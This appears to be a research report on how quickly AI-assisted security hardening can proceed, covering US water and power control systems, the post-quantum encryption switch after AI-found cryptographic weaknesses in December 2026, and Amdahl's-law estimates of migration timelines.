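Suppose a town stores its drinking water in a tank. A *programmable logic controller*, a small, rugged computer, reads the water level from a sensor and starts a pump when it falls below two metres. Software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects readings from many such controllers and shows them on a screen, where an operator can also start or stop the pump. All of this is operational technology. The office computers that send out the water bills are not, although their network may be connected to the one that runs the pump.

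Utilities used to keep industrial control systems largely separate from other networks. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), an audit for the US Congress, explains that connecting them saves labour. In some rural areas one operator runs several small water systems that are far apart, and suppliers log in remotely to maintain equipment. Each connection also gives attackers a possible way in.

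### Why updates take so long

Control equipment can stay in service for 10 to 20 years, the range Wallace gave for products in critical infrastructure. GAO found that water utilities keep using old controllers because they still work and would be expensive to replace. The manufacturers may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. AI could make this worse. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in the trade magazine POWER, expects many suppliers to fix their current products and abandon older versions, leaving a "glut of unsupported software and firmware".

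Operators may also have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a patch. If a plant has one shutdown a year, the wait averages six months, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up at hacking. Some operators won't install the patch even then, because it might disrupt a controller that has worked reliably for years.

Some controllers protect people, for instance by shutting down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. After changing one of these controllers, engineers may have to repeat the safety tests and get the system approved again. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* gives medical devices as another example of equipment that regulation makes hard to update.

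Patches can't fix some weaknesses. Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol from 1979, has no way to check who sent a command. A controller that uses Modbus carries out any valid command it receives, even if its software has no bugs.

Most industrial flaws are not urgent. Dragos judged that 3% of those from 2025 needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or be handled by other means, and the rest weren't worth fixing. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) covers 2,203 serious industrial flaws from 2024 and 2025, of which attackers are known to have used 29 (1.3%). But these figures mostly predate AI models that can build exploits cheaply. If attackers ignored the other flaws because exploiting them took too much skilled work, the share they exploit could rise.

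### The 35-day rule for power grids

North American power companies must follow CIP-007, a patching rule from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Suppose a company last reviewed new patches on December 31, and a supplier publishes one on January 1.

1. By February 4, 35 days after its last review, the company must decide whether the patch applies to its equipment.
2. If it does, the company has another 35 days, until March 11, to install the patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way.

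So the company can leave the equipment untouched for 69 days and still comply, and it never strictly has to install the patch. NERC's *CIP-007-7* sets no maximum length for a plan, and one of the company's own managers can approve an extension. Rosemond's *Security Patch Management* describes the same cycle in CIP-007-6, the version that power companies were still following in 2026.

The rule covers only systems whose failure could have a medium or high impact on the grid, and it leaves out flaws that have no patch. *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the grid, advises companies to track those flaws anyway.

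A stricter deadline could force companies to choose between breaking the rule and risking a blackout, so the flexibility is reasonable. But a 35-day review cycle is slow when attackers start using some flaws within four days of disclosure, as they did with BeyondTrust's software. The rule does at least make companies track patches and write down what they will do about them, while US water utilities have no comparable rule.

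### Why water utilities are harder to protect

The US has about 170,000 water systems, including 153,000 for drinking water, some of which serve a single school or campground. CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by three security experts, reports about 450 large systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones and 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer. The large and medium-sized systems supply most of the population, so protecting only those 5,000 or so would still help most people.

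Nobody seems to have counted how many utilities employ security staff. GAO's interviews suggest that some of the largest do but that small and medium-sized ones generally don't, because they can't match other employers' pay or aren't sure they need anyone. AWWA's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025) reports that a quarter of the small systems surveyed said they had limited ability to put security measures in place. Many utilities may not know which systems they need to protect. WaterISAC's *Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that only 31% of the utilities in an earlier survey had identified all their networked operational technology. That survey was voluntary, so the true share may have been lower.

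In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require cybersecurity checks without a new law by telling states that their regular inspections of drinking-water systems had to cover operational technology. Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and two water industry associations sued, according to The Record's *EPA says litigation from Republicans and water companies forced withdrawal* (2023). A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and EPA withdrew it in October. Fox (2023) wrote in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* that the agency still considered such measures essential, but it could now only encourage states to check voluntarily.

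A weaker requirement from 2018 still applies to utilities that serve more than 3,300 people. They must assess their risks, including cyberattacks, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to EPA that they have done so, but the law doesn't require anyone to review the assessment or make the utility carry out the plan. Wastewater systems are exempt from the requirement.

A bill introduced in the Senate in 2026 would set security standards for water systems according to their size or risk and provide $600 million a year. CyberScoop counts roughly 50,000 systems, so an equal split would give each one $12,000 a year, far less than a security engineer's salary. Systems would get more for the money if they shared specialists.

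The Water Watch Center, which opened in August 2026, already does this on a small scale. It pays security companies to monitor and advise rural utilities, at no charge to the utilities. The center is a joint effort by a group of volunteer hackers and the National Rural Water Association, one of the two associations that had sued EPA (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 100 systems had contacted it by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is equivalent to about 0.2% of the country's small systems.

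### Attacks in 2026 and Volt Typhoon

Attacks on industrial control systems predate advanced AI. In December 2023, US agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran had broken into industrial controllers exposed to the internet. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and other agencies, April 2026, updated July 22) gave a similar warning.

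Five days after the update, a wave of attacks on water utilities began. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the attacks had affected utilities in at least seven states by July 30. Operators could not monitor or control some equipment, and the attacks caused flooding and a loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The count later reached at least a dozen states, with more than 30 systems targeted in Minnesota alone, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*.

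The agencies' first recommendation was to disconnect the controllers from the public internet. This needs no new technology, and the danger had been publicly known for more than two and a half years. The utilities that were hit had plenty of time, so more time would probably not have helped them without money or staff to do the work.

Other intruders have stayed quiet. In February 2024, US agencies and their foreign partners reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had broken into the office networks of American water, energy, transport and communications organizations. According to GAO, officials were highly confident that the group could move from those networks to operational technology and disrupt essential services. They believed it was preparing for a possible crisis or war with the US.

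Dragos (2026) reports that a group whose activity overlaps with Volt Typhoon's gained access to US pipeline operations and studied what would make them shut down. The public evidence comes from governments and security companies, and outsiders can't check most of it. If it is accurate, faster patching would come too late for some organizations, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

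An article from the Center for AI Safety argues that serious attacks on infrastructure have been rare mainly because governments fear the consequences. AI could give similar abilities to groups with less to lose, so a decade without a serious attack doesn't show that a utility's defenses are good.

### Hardening that doesn't depend on patches

A utility can put a firewall between its office and control networks and allow only the few connections the plant needs, so a break-in on the billing computer is less likely to reach the pumps. Many companies haven't done this well. Dragos found poor separation in 81% of its assessments, though its customers may not be typical.

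A *one-way link*, or data diode, is stricter. It can consist of a light transmitter on the plant's side and a receiver on the office side, with no hardware for sending anything back. Office staff can still see the tank levels, but an attacker can't use the link to send commands to the plant, even if the office software has many flaws. But suppliers and operators can't use it for remote control either.

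Operators can also switch to manual control if an attack gets through. In November 2023 a Pennsylvania water authority shut off pumps with compromised controllers, then ran them by hand without interrupting the supply. But a SANS Institute survey found that 39% of water facilities could not operate manually during an attack or weren't sure they could. Staff get little practice, since turning off the automatic controls could disrupt the water supply. A utility may also have too few people to run several sites by hand at once.

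Idaho National Laboratory recommends starting from the worst possible outcomes. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out exactly how the plant performs them, and change the plant so that no computer can cause the worst failures.

Chlorine dosing is a simple example. Suppose a plant normally adds 1 milligram per litre, the legal limit is 4, and the pump can deliver 20. A malicious command could then make the water unsafe. If the utility installs a pump that can deliver at most 3 milligrams per litre at the plant's lowest flow, the dose stays under the limit whatever command the computer sends. The drawback is that operators can no longer add a very high dose quickly when they have a good reason to.

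Published figures on what these measures cost and how long they take are scarce. The times below are rough estimates based on the work involved:

| Measure | Likely time | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the public internet | Hours to weeks | Site visits, or a secure gateway for remote access |
| Separate office and control networks | Weeks to months | Firewalls and an engineer who knows the plant |
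| Install a one-way link | Weeks to months | Special hardware, less remote control |
| Prepare for manual operation | Weeks to months if manual controls exist | Training and extra staff |
| Engineer out the worst outcomes | Months to years | A detailed study, new equipment and perhaps a shutdown |

Steffenson, who works for Idaho National Laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that redesign is becoming more competitive because it is a one-time investment, while the costs of monitoring and responding to attacks keep rising. Steffenson gives no cost figures. The argument is plausible for a large plant, but a village utility can't commission a detailed engineering study. It would benefit more from standard designs, such as a list of safe pump sizes.

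Shared suppliers could also speed up hardening. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims of the July attacks had similar networks set up by outside companies. This similarity may have let the attackers repeat their success. Such a company could correct its standard design once and apply the correction for all its customers, which would be much quicker than teaching thousands of small utilities to do it themselves.

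### What AI has contributed so far

AI has done less for working plants than for ordinary software. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that AI's best defensive results still come from controlled tests and pilot projects, not broad use in infrastructure. Anthropic added some power and water organizations to Project Glasswing in June. In July, according to S&P Global, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to identify the most important threats and fixes for government and private defenders.

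Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* describes a federal warning that attackers were using AI-assisted tools to find and target vulnerable controllers.

Sorting through security advisories is a good early use of AI for defenders. CISA published 508 industrial advisories in 2025. An engineer who spent half an hour on each would need more than six working weeks to read them all. An AI model could quickly pick out those that apply to a particular plant, but it would need an accurate list of the plant's equipment, which many utilities lack. AI could also draft firewall rules or check whether the program on a controller still matches the approved copy.

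Finding and fixing flaws is harder because utilities own their controllers but rarely have the source code. AI models can analyse compiled programs, as the proofs from autumn 2026 showed, but the owner still usually depends on the manufacturer for a patch. If the manufacturer has abandoned the product, the owner can use the discovery of a flaw only to decide what to isolate.

Fixes are also hard to test. A water utility can't try out a new version as freely as Bun's developers could, because it typically has one plant, which has to keep supplying the town. To test safely, the utility would need spare controllers connected to a realistic simulation of its pumps and pipes. AI could help build the simulation, but engineers would have to check it against the real plant before trusting it.

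Monitoring is less risky than changing the controllers. Dragos reports that organizations with thorough monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with an industry average of 42 days. Dragos sells such monitoring, and organizations that can afford it probably have better defenses in other ways. AI can analyze only the data a plant collects, and 71% of the water facilities in the SANS survey had little or no monitoring of their control networks.

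An AI monitor that can also give commands could cause the disruption it is meant to prevent, for example by stopping a pump after a false alarm. Utilities can avoid this by running the AI on the office side of a one-way link that only carries data out of the plant. The AI can still warn operators about a problem, but it can't send commands to the plant through that link, even if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over.

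## The switch to quantum-resistant encryption

Some US water utilities still had controllers on the public internet more than two years after the government warned that hackers were breaking into them. By contrast, standards bodies and internet companies began work on replacing the world's encryption about a decade ago, to prepare for a kind of quantum computer that nobody has yet built. That work became useful sooner than they expected, because in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

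### What the new algorithms replace

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first agree on a secret key for encrypting their messages (*key exchange*), and the bank proves its identity with a *digital signature*. Both steps rely on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. For example, multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easier than finding the two factors of 3,233. RSA-2048, a widely used version of the RSA algorithm, relies on the difficulty of factoring a number 617 digits long. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor such a number quickly. Cryptographers therefore designed *post-quantum* algorithms, which rely on different problems and should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The main ones use *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

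The switch is urgent long before a quantum computer can break today's encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital sends patient records that must stay secret for 25 years, and the first quantum computer able to decrypt them arrives in 2036. The hospital would have had to switch by 2011 to protect every record for the full 25 years. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

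Signatures were less urgent because an attacker who learns to forge a bank's signature in 2036 can't go back and impersonate the bank in a conversation from 2026. Governments have therefore generally put key exchange first.

### Target dates

The US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for candidate algorithms in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Researchers spent much of the intervening time trying to break the candidates. Cloudflare has had post-quantum encryption on by default since 2022, before the standards were final.

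Most government deadlines are still years away. The main US ones come from an executive order of June 22, 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Separate rules cover *national security systems*, the government's classified and military networks, and NSA (2026) summarized them in October:

| Systems | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial products for US national security systems | Able to use the new algorithms | From 2027 |
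| Older US national security systems that can't use them | Phased out | By 2030 |
| Most important other US federal systems | New key exchange | End of 2030 |
| US federal contractors, under a planned rule | Follow the new standards | End of 2030 |
| Highest-priority UK systems | Complete the switch | End of 2030 |
| Most important other US federal systems | New signatures | End of 2031 |
| All US federal agencies | Complete the switch | 2035 |

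Sources disagree on whether the 2035 deadline still applies. Sectigo's *The U.S. government pushes internal PQC migration deadline from 2035 to 2031* says the order replaced it. But the order does not mention 2035, and its 2030 and 2031 dates apply only to the most important systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish the switch.

Governments have published far more about their deadlines than about their progress. The order requires the NSA to report on national security systems by December 19, 2026 and every year after that. These reports go to the President, and the order does not require them to be made public. Agencies must also submit plans for their other important systems, but a plan does not show how many systems have switched.

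Many organizations don't yet know where they use the old algorithms, which may be inside products from dozens of suppliers. The order gives CISA until March 2027 to specify the contents of a *cryptographic bill of materials*, a list of the cryptography in a product. Organizations could use these lists to check their products automatically.

### Key exchange on the web

Cloudflare publishes better data because so much web traffic passes through its network. In the company's review of 2025, 52% of human web traffic used post-quantum encryption, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. The share was over 65% in April 2026, according to heise online's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*, and 73% in December, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts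 the share of British internet traffic at about 70%.

The switch was fast because a few companies control both ends of many connections. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* explains that a connection is protected only if both the browser and the server support the new encryption. Chrome, Edge and Firefox support it and normally update themselves. Cloudflare turned it on for every website it serves. A bakery with a website behind Cloudflare and a customer with an up-to-date browser both got the protection without doing anything.

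The companies also reduced the risk of switching by keeping the old method alongside the new one. In this *hybrid* key exchange:

1. The browser and server agree on one secret with X25519, an established method.
2. They agree on a second secret with ML-KEM, the new lattice-based standard.
3. They combine the two secrets into the key that encrypts the conversation.

An attacker who has recorded the exchange must break both methods to calculate the key. If researchers find a serious flaw in ML-KEM, the connection is at least as safe as it was before ML-KEM was added. That makes it much easier to adopt a new algorithm early.

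Cloudflare's figure counts only connections between browsers and Cloudflare, which may then have to fetch the page from the website owner's server. Cloudflare tests which encryption methods those servers support and uses a post-quantum one where it can. An owner with an old server still has to upgrade it to make that second connection quantum-resistant.

Adoption also seems to have slowed. The share rose by about 13 percentage points between the 2025 review and April, then by about eight between April and December. Many of the remaining visitors probably use old browsers or devices, which the companies can't easily update.

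### Certificates, devices and payments

The 73% of connections with the new key exchange still use the old kind of *certificate*, a signed digital document that proves a website's identity. According to Cloudflare, certificates are harder to change because signing keys stay in use for a long time and the work depends on other companies' systems and on the organizations that issue certificates (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

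The new signatures are also much larger than current ones. A signature made with ML-DSA-44, a version of the new signature standard, takes up 2,420 bytes, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238*. That is about 38 times the size of a common current signature, which takes up 64 bytes, and a browser usually checks several signatures for each new connection. Cloudflare has been testing a more compact design with Chrome, called Merkle Tree Certificates, in which one signature can cover a large batch of certificates.

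Post-quantum certificates protect a website from impersonation only once browsers stop accepting the old kind. If a bank gets a post-quantum certificate but its customers' browsers still accept old ones, an attacker who can forge an old certificate can still impersonate the bank. But when browsers stop accepting old certificates, websites that have not switched will stop working in those browsers. Key exchange is easier to replace gradually because each connection that uses the new method is safer immediately.

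Devices with built-in software (*firmware*) are even harder to switch. A controller checks the manufacturer's signature before it installs an update, and some devices have the checking method permanently built into a chip. If attackers learn to forge that signature, they can install their own software, and the manufacturer may be unable to change the check. The NSA warns that some of this equipment will need replacing. It advises buyers to demand post-quantum signatures now, since a controller bought in 2026 may still be running in the 2040s.

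Card payments have a similar problem, because banks, card makers, shops and the companies that connect them must all support a new method before anyone can switch off the old one. There are few public figures comparable to Cloudflare's for devices or payments, so the 73% is weak evidence of how far the economy as a whole has progressed.

### The findings of December 2026

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to quantum-resistant encryption. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Amazon,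 Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the faster switch.

The UK confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

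Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and patching individual programs cannot remove them. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

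Neither the companies nor the governments named an algorithm. The companies said NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. In its guidance, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA, a stronger version, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch. The NSA also tells operators to remove several widely used methods that the government has not approved, but does not say that anyone has broken them.

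Some confusion came from research that Anthropic published on November 30 about lattices, the basis of the main new standards. Anthropic said the research lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods, but that today's systems were safe. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Whitehouse and the two companies have said that the weaknesses in current cryptography are a separate matter.

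Large organizations have reason to hurry even if there is no immediate threat, because switching takes them years and attackers may already have recorded their traffic. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

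Naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look, as the leak about PHP did in October. But secrecy also hinders defenders, because a bank that doesn't know the name can't start with the systems that use the algorithm, and has to treat all its old public-key cryptography as suspect. Other researchers may also find the weaknesses, since two companies already have. The companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

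### How the early start helped

A replacement was already in place because people had been preparing for quantum computers. When the companies found the weaknesses, NIST had finished its standards, browsers supported one of them, and most human traffic to Cloudflare used it. If work had begun only in December 2026 and NIST had again needed eight years to choose algorithms, the standards would have been ready around the end of 2034.

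The early start also let some companies bring their deadlines forward by years. In the spring of 2026, Cloudflare aimed to finish by 2029, citing advances in quantum hardware and software. On December 3, Cloudflare (2026) moved its target to 2027 because AI had sped up research. It plans to be ready to issue its new website certificates by the end of March. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

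Government target dates have changed less. The NCSC kept its 2030 target for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse said organizations could no longer treat it as optional just because quantum computers might never arrive.

Nobody has published a measurement of how quickly open-weight models catch up at cryptographic research. If the lag were the same six to seven months that Epoch AI found for hacking, counted from December 5, open-weight models would catch up in June or early July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would have just finished their switch, while the main government deadlines would still be about three and a half years away. This estimate is rough because the companies found the weaknesses earlier and have not released the models.

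The early start was also partly lucky, because the weaknesses were in the old algorithms and not the new ones. A hybrid key exchange gives some protection if either the old or the new algorithm is weak, but a device that can run only one algorithm has no such backup.

Security agencies therefore want organizations to be able to change algorithms again, an ability known as *cryptographic agility*. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) includes it in the current switch because cryptography is developing faster than usual. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats agility as a better sign of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. The NSA asks for equipment with spare memory and processing power for future updates. This makes each device somewhat more expensive, but replacing thousands of controllers after the next discovery would cost far more.

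## What the cases imply for the speed of AI-assisted hardening

AI has made some engineering work more than twenty times faster, but it has shortened whole hardening projects much less. In most of the eight cases, the longest delays came from checking the work, getting it to users or replacing equipment, and AI has so far done little to shorten those delays.

### The eight cases compared

The cases count different things, so their shares are not directly comparable.

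| Case | Start | Wide use | Share covered | Main delay | Who controlled the change | Stage AI has sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android's move to Rust | 2019 | About 2025 | Just over half of Google's new low-level code | Old flaws take years to disappear | Google | Finding flaws in old code |
| CHERI processors | 2010 | Not yet | Almost none | Too few chips and buyers | Chip makers, programmers and customers | None documented |
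| seL4 and proved software | 2009 (first proof) | Not yet | A few products, plus 123 libraries with AI-written proofs | Cost of proofs, missing drivers | Each product's maker | Writing proofs |
| AI translation to Rust | 2025 | 2026 for Bun, not yet for C libraries | All of Bun, few C libraries | Checking, persuading users to switch | Bun's owner, volunteers elsewhere | Engineering |
| AI bug-finding in open source | April 2026 | Searching in 2026, fixing not yet | 12% of reported flaws patched | People must assess each report | Mostly volunteer maintainers | Finding flaws |
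| PHP patches | August 2026 | October 2026 at large web hosts | At most about half of PHP websites | Agreeing on a fix, outdated versions | PHP's developers, then each website owner | Finding and demonstrating the flaws |
| Power and water controls | December 2023 (US warning) | Not yet | Unknown | Money, staff, old equipment | Thousands of utilities and their suppliers | Little so far |
| Quantum-resistant key exchange | 2016 | 2025 | 73% of human traffic to Cloudflare | Setting standards | Browser makers and Cloudflare | None, though AI made it more urgent |

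The fast cases tended to have one owner, good tests, automatic updates, a firm deadline and no need for new hardware. Comparisons within a single case are the best evidence for each factor, because fewer other things differ.

Companies patched flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November 2, so most of the delay came after they acknowledged the reports.

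Testing mattered most in code translation, where an AI agent made far more mistakes if it didn't test its work. Almost nobody has switched website certificates, while key exchange has been upgraded much more widely, in large part because browsers updated automatically.

Deadlines seem to work when missing them has consequences. Vendors fixed most of Project Zero's early findings within 90 days because Project Zero would otherwise publish the details while users were still exposed. CISA's request for memory-safety roadmaps also had a deadline, but no penalty for missing it, and nobody knows how many companies complied.

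New hardware adds years to hardening, even for capable companies. Arm's memory tagging took five years to reach a phone, and CHERI's first product chips arrived 16 years after the project began.

Eight cases are too few to show how much each advantage contributes, especially because the advantages tend to occur together. Bun had one owner, excellent tests and no need for new hardware. A small water utility typically depends on a supplier for changes, has no spare plant to test them on and may need new controllers.

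### Amdahl's law

In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, the blogger evnm uses a recipe to explain why faster coding speeds up whole projects so little. If the recipe calls for 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting, ready-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, but dinner still takes 46 minutes.

The rule comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who applied it in 1967 to computers with several processors. If one stage takes a share P of the total time and becomes s times faster, then:

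new total = old total × (1 − P + P/s)

If engineering takes up 40% of a six-year migration, it accounts for 2.4 years. AI that makes engineering 20 times faster would cut that to about six weeks. The other 3.6 years would stay the same, so the whole migration would still take about 3.7 years, making it only 1.6 times as fast.

The table shows how many years the same migration would take with other shares and speeds:

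| Engineering's share of the time | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

If engineering takes 40% of the total time, making it instant rather than five times faster saves less than six additional months. Better coding models therefore add little once engineering is already fast, unless they also help with the other stages.

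The software company LogicStar has collected estimates of the share of an engineer's time spent writing code. They range from 11% to 43%, and LogicStar attributes most of the spread to different definitions. The technology publisher O'Reilly puts the share at about 20%. Engineering a migration also includes design and debugging, so 40% is plausible but not a cautious choice.

The best measurement comes from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Amdahl's law would give that result if writing code were about 24% of the work.

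Amdahl's law fits these results only loosely, because it describes the time needed to finish a fixed job, while Demirer and colleagues counted output. They could not measure software quality directly, and some of the extra code may have made each release bigger. But they also attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. In their model, AI output and human effort substitute for each other so poorly that even unlimited code would produce a limited number of extra releases.

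Companies with the best models have the same problem. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

### Speeding up the other stages

A large hardening project has five stages. Its owners choose what to change, do the engineering, check the result, release it, and get it installed. The next table divides the six-year migration among them and shows what happens as AI speeds up more stages. The division is illustrative, and all figures are in years:

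| Stage | Without AI | Engineering 20 times faster | Checking also 4 times faster | Installation also 2 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Engineering | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Checking | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Release | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Installation | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Total | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The total time falls below two years only when AI helps with all three long stages. Installation then takes almost half of the total.

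The figure for engineering has the most support. Bun's rewrite took 11 days instead of an estimated year, which is about 33 times as fast. An AI agent wrote a compiler proof more than 20 times as fast as a researcher had written a similar one. Both projects suited AI because a computer could check much of the work.

The figure for checking is a guess. AI can write tests for a small library for a few dollars, and a proof checker can accept or reject millions of lines without human help. But tests missed faults in translations from all 11 tools that Hassnain examined, and somebody still has to decide whether a specification describes the right behaviour.

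The figure for installation is also a guess. In the latest measurements, the median time companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to Verizon data in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Installation also involves more than software, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, stresses that fixing the code is not the same as fixing the problem.

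Choosing targets and releasing the result are short stages, but they can hold up everything else. AI can rank a company's systems by risk only if the company knows which systems it has, and many companies do not know where they use PHP or old encryption. Releases depend on people's stamina. The OpenJS Foundation's team for publishing vulnerabilities in JavaScript projects paused its work from September 17 to October 6, 2026, so that volunteers could rest. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that no emergency came up, and that September was still the team's busiest month on record, with 34 published vulnerabilities.

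Amdahl's law also assumes that speeding up one stage does not slow down another. That assumption failed for curl when AI bug-finding brought its maintainers roughly 20 times as many reports as a year before. If AI made engineering 20 times faster but doubled checking time because people had to review a lot of unfamiliar code, the six-year migration would take 4.9 years instead of 3.7. CSIS also cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time.

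In another respect, the law is too pessimistic, because it treats the stages as consecutive, while real projects overlap them. Google shipped its first Rust components years before it wrote most of the others, and each one protected users as soon as it reached their phones.

### Estimates for three groups

The ranges below are original estimates based on the eight cases, not published figures. They cover a large change, such as replacing the most exposed C code or moving to new encryption, and end when more than half of the intended systems have it. They assume that:

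- the project has money and a decision to go ahead on the first day
- any standard it needs already exists
- engineers use the AI models available in late 2026
- the stages follow one another.

| Stage | Software its vendor updates automatically | Company networks | Control systems and new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | 1–2 months | 2–6 months | 6–12 months |
| Engineering | 1–3 months | 1–3 months | 6–18 months |
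| Checking | 2–6 months | 3–9 months | 6–18 months |
| Release | 1 month | 1–3 months | 6–24 months |
| Installation | 1–12 months | 6–18 months | 3–10 years |
| Total | 6 months–2 years | 1–3 years | 5–16 years |

For automatically updated software, the fast end of the range is similar to Bun's timeline, with more time for checking because attackers target browsers and phones more directly. The slow end allows for a rollout like Cloudflare's. Cloudflare turned on the new key exchange in 2022, but the share of its human traffic using it didn't pass half until 2025, partly because the standard wasn't final until 2024.

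Companies typically take one and a half to three and a half months to install each patch on their networks, based on medians from Verizon and Moody's. A large change needs several rounds of this work, and other programs on the network may need changes first.

Control systems take longest because their equipment is old. A utility that replaces its controllers evenly over 20 years needs ten years to replace half of them. The three-year estimate assumes somebody pays to scrap working machines early. Release takes up to two years because it includes manufacturing and safety approval. Engineering is only about a tenth of the total time in this group, so even instant engineering would save little.

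Open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by six to seven months. Only the fastest projects in the first group would finish in that time. A vendor that started in December 2026 and needed six months would finish in June 2027, about when an open-weight model might first be able to break into a network like Zero Energy. Hardening most company networks would take at least twice as long, and hardening control systems would take many times as long.

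The order of the work therefore matters as much as its total length. Suppose a company needs 26 months to harden its network at a steady pace, so that a quarter of the work is done after six and a half months. If that quarter includes every system reachable from the internet, an attacker has to find another way in, such as a stolen password. The most exposed systems may be no safer than before if the company started with whatever was easiest.

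Smaller measures can also protect systems until the large change is ready. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that patching can take years at worst, but configuration changes and network controls may provide a buffer until a patch arrives. Replacing a utility's controllers takes longer than the head start, but the utility can often take them off the public internet within weeks, well before the head start ends.

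### What an emergency could change

The estimates may be too long, because past delays often reflected weak incentives rather than the difficulty of the work. PHP's developers could not agree on a fix for a flaw first noticed in 2024, but released one 71 days after researchers reported a working exploit. Cloudflare moved its target date for the encryption switch two years earlier.

Large vendors also responded quickly to the first results from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

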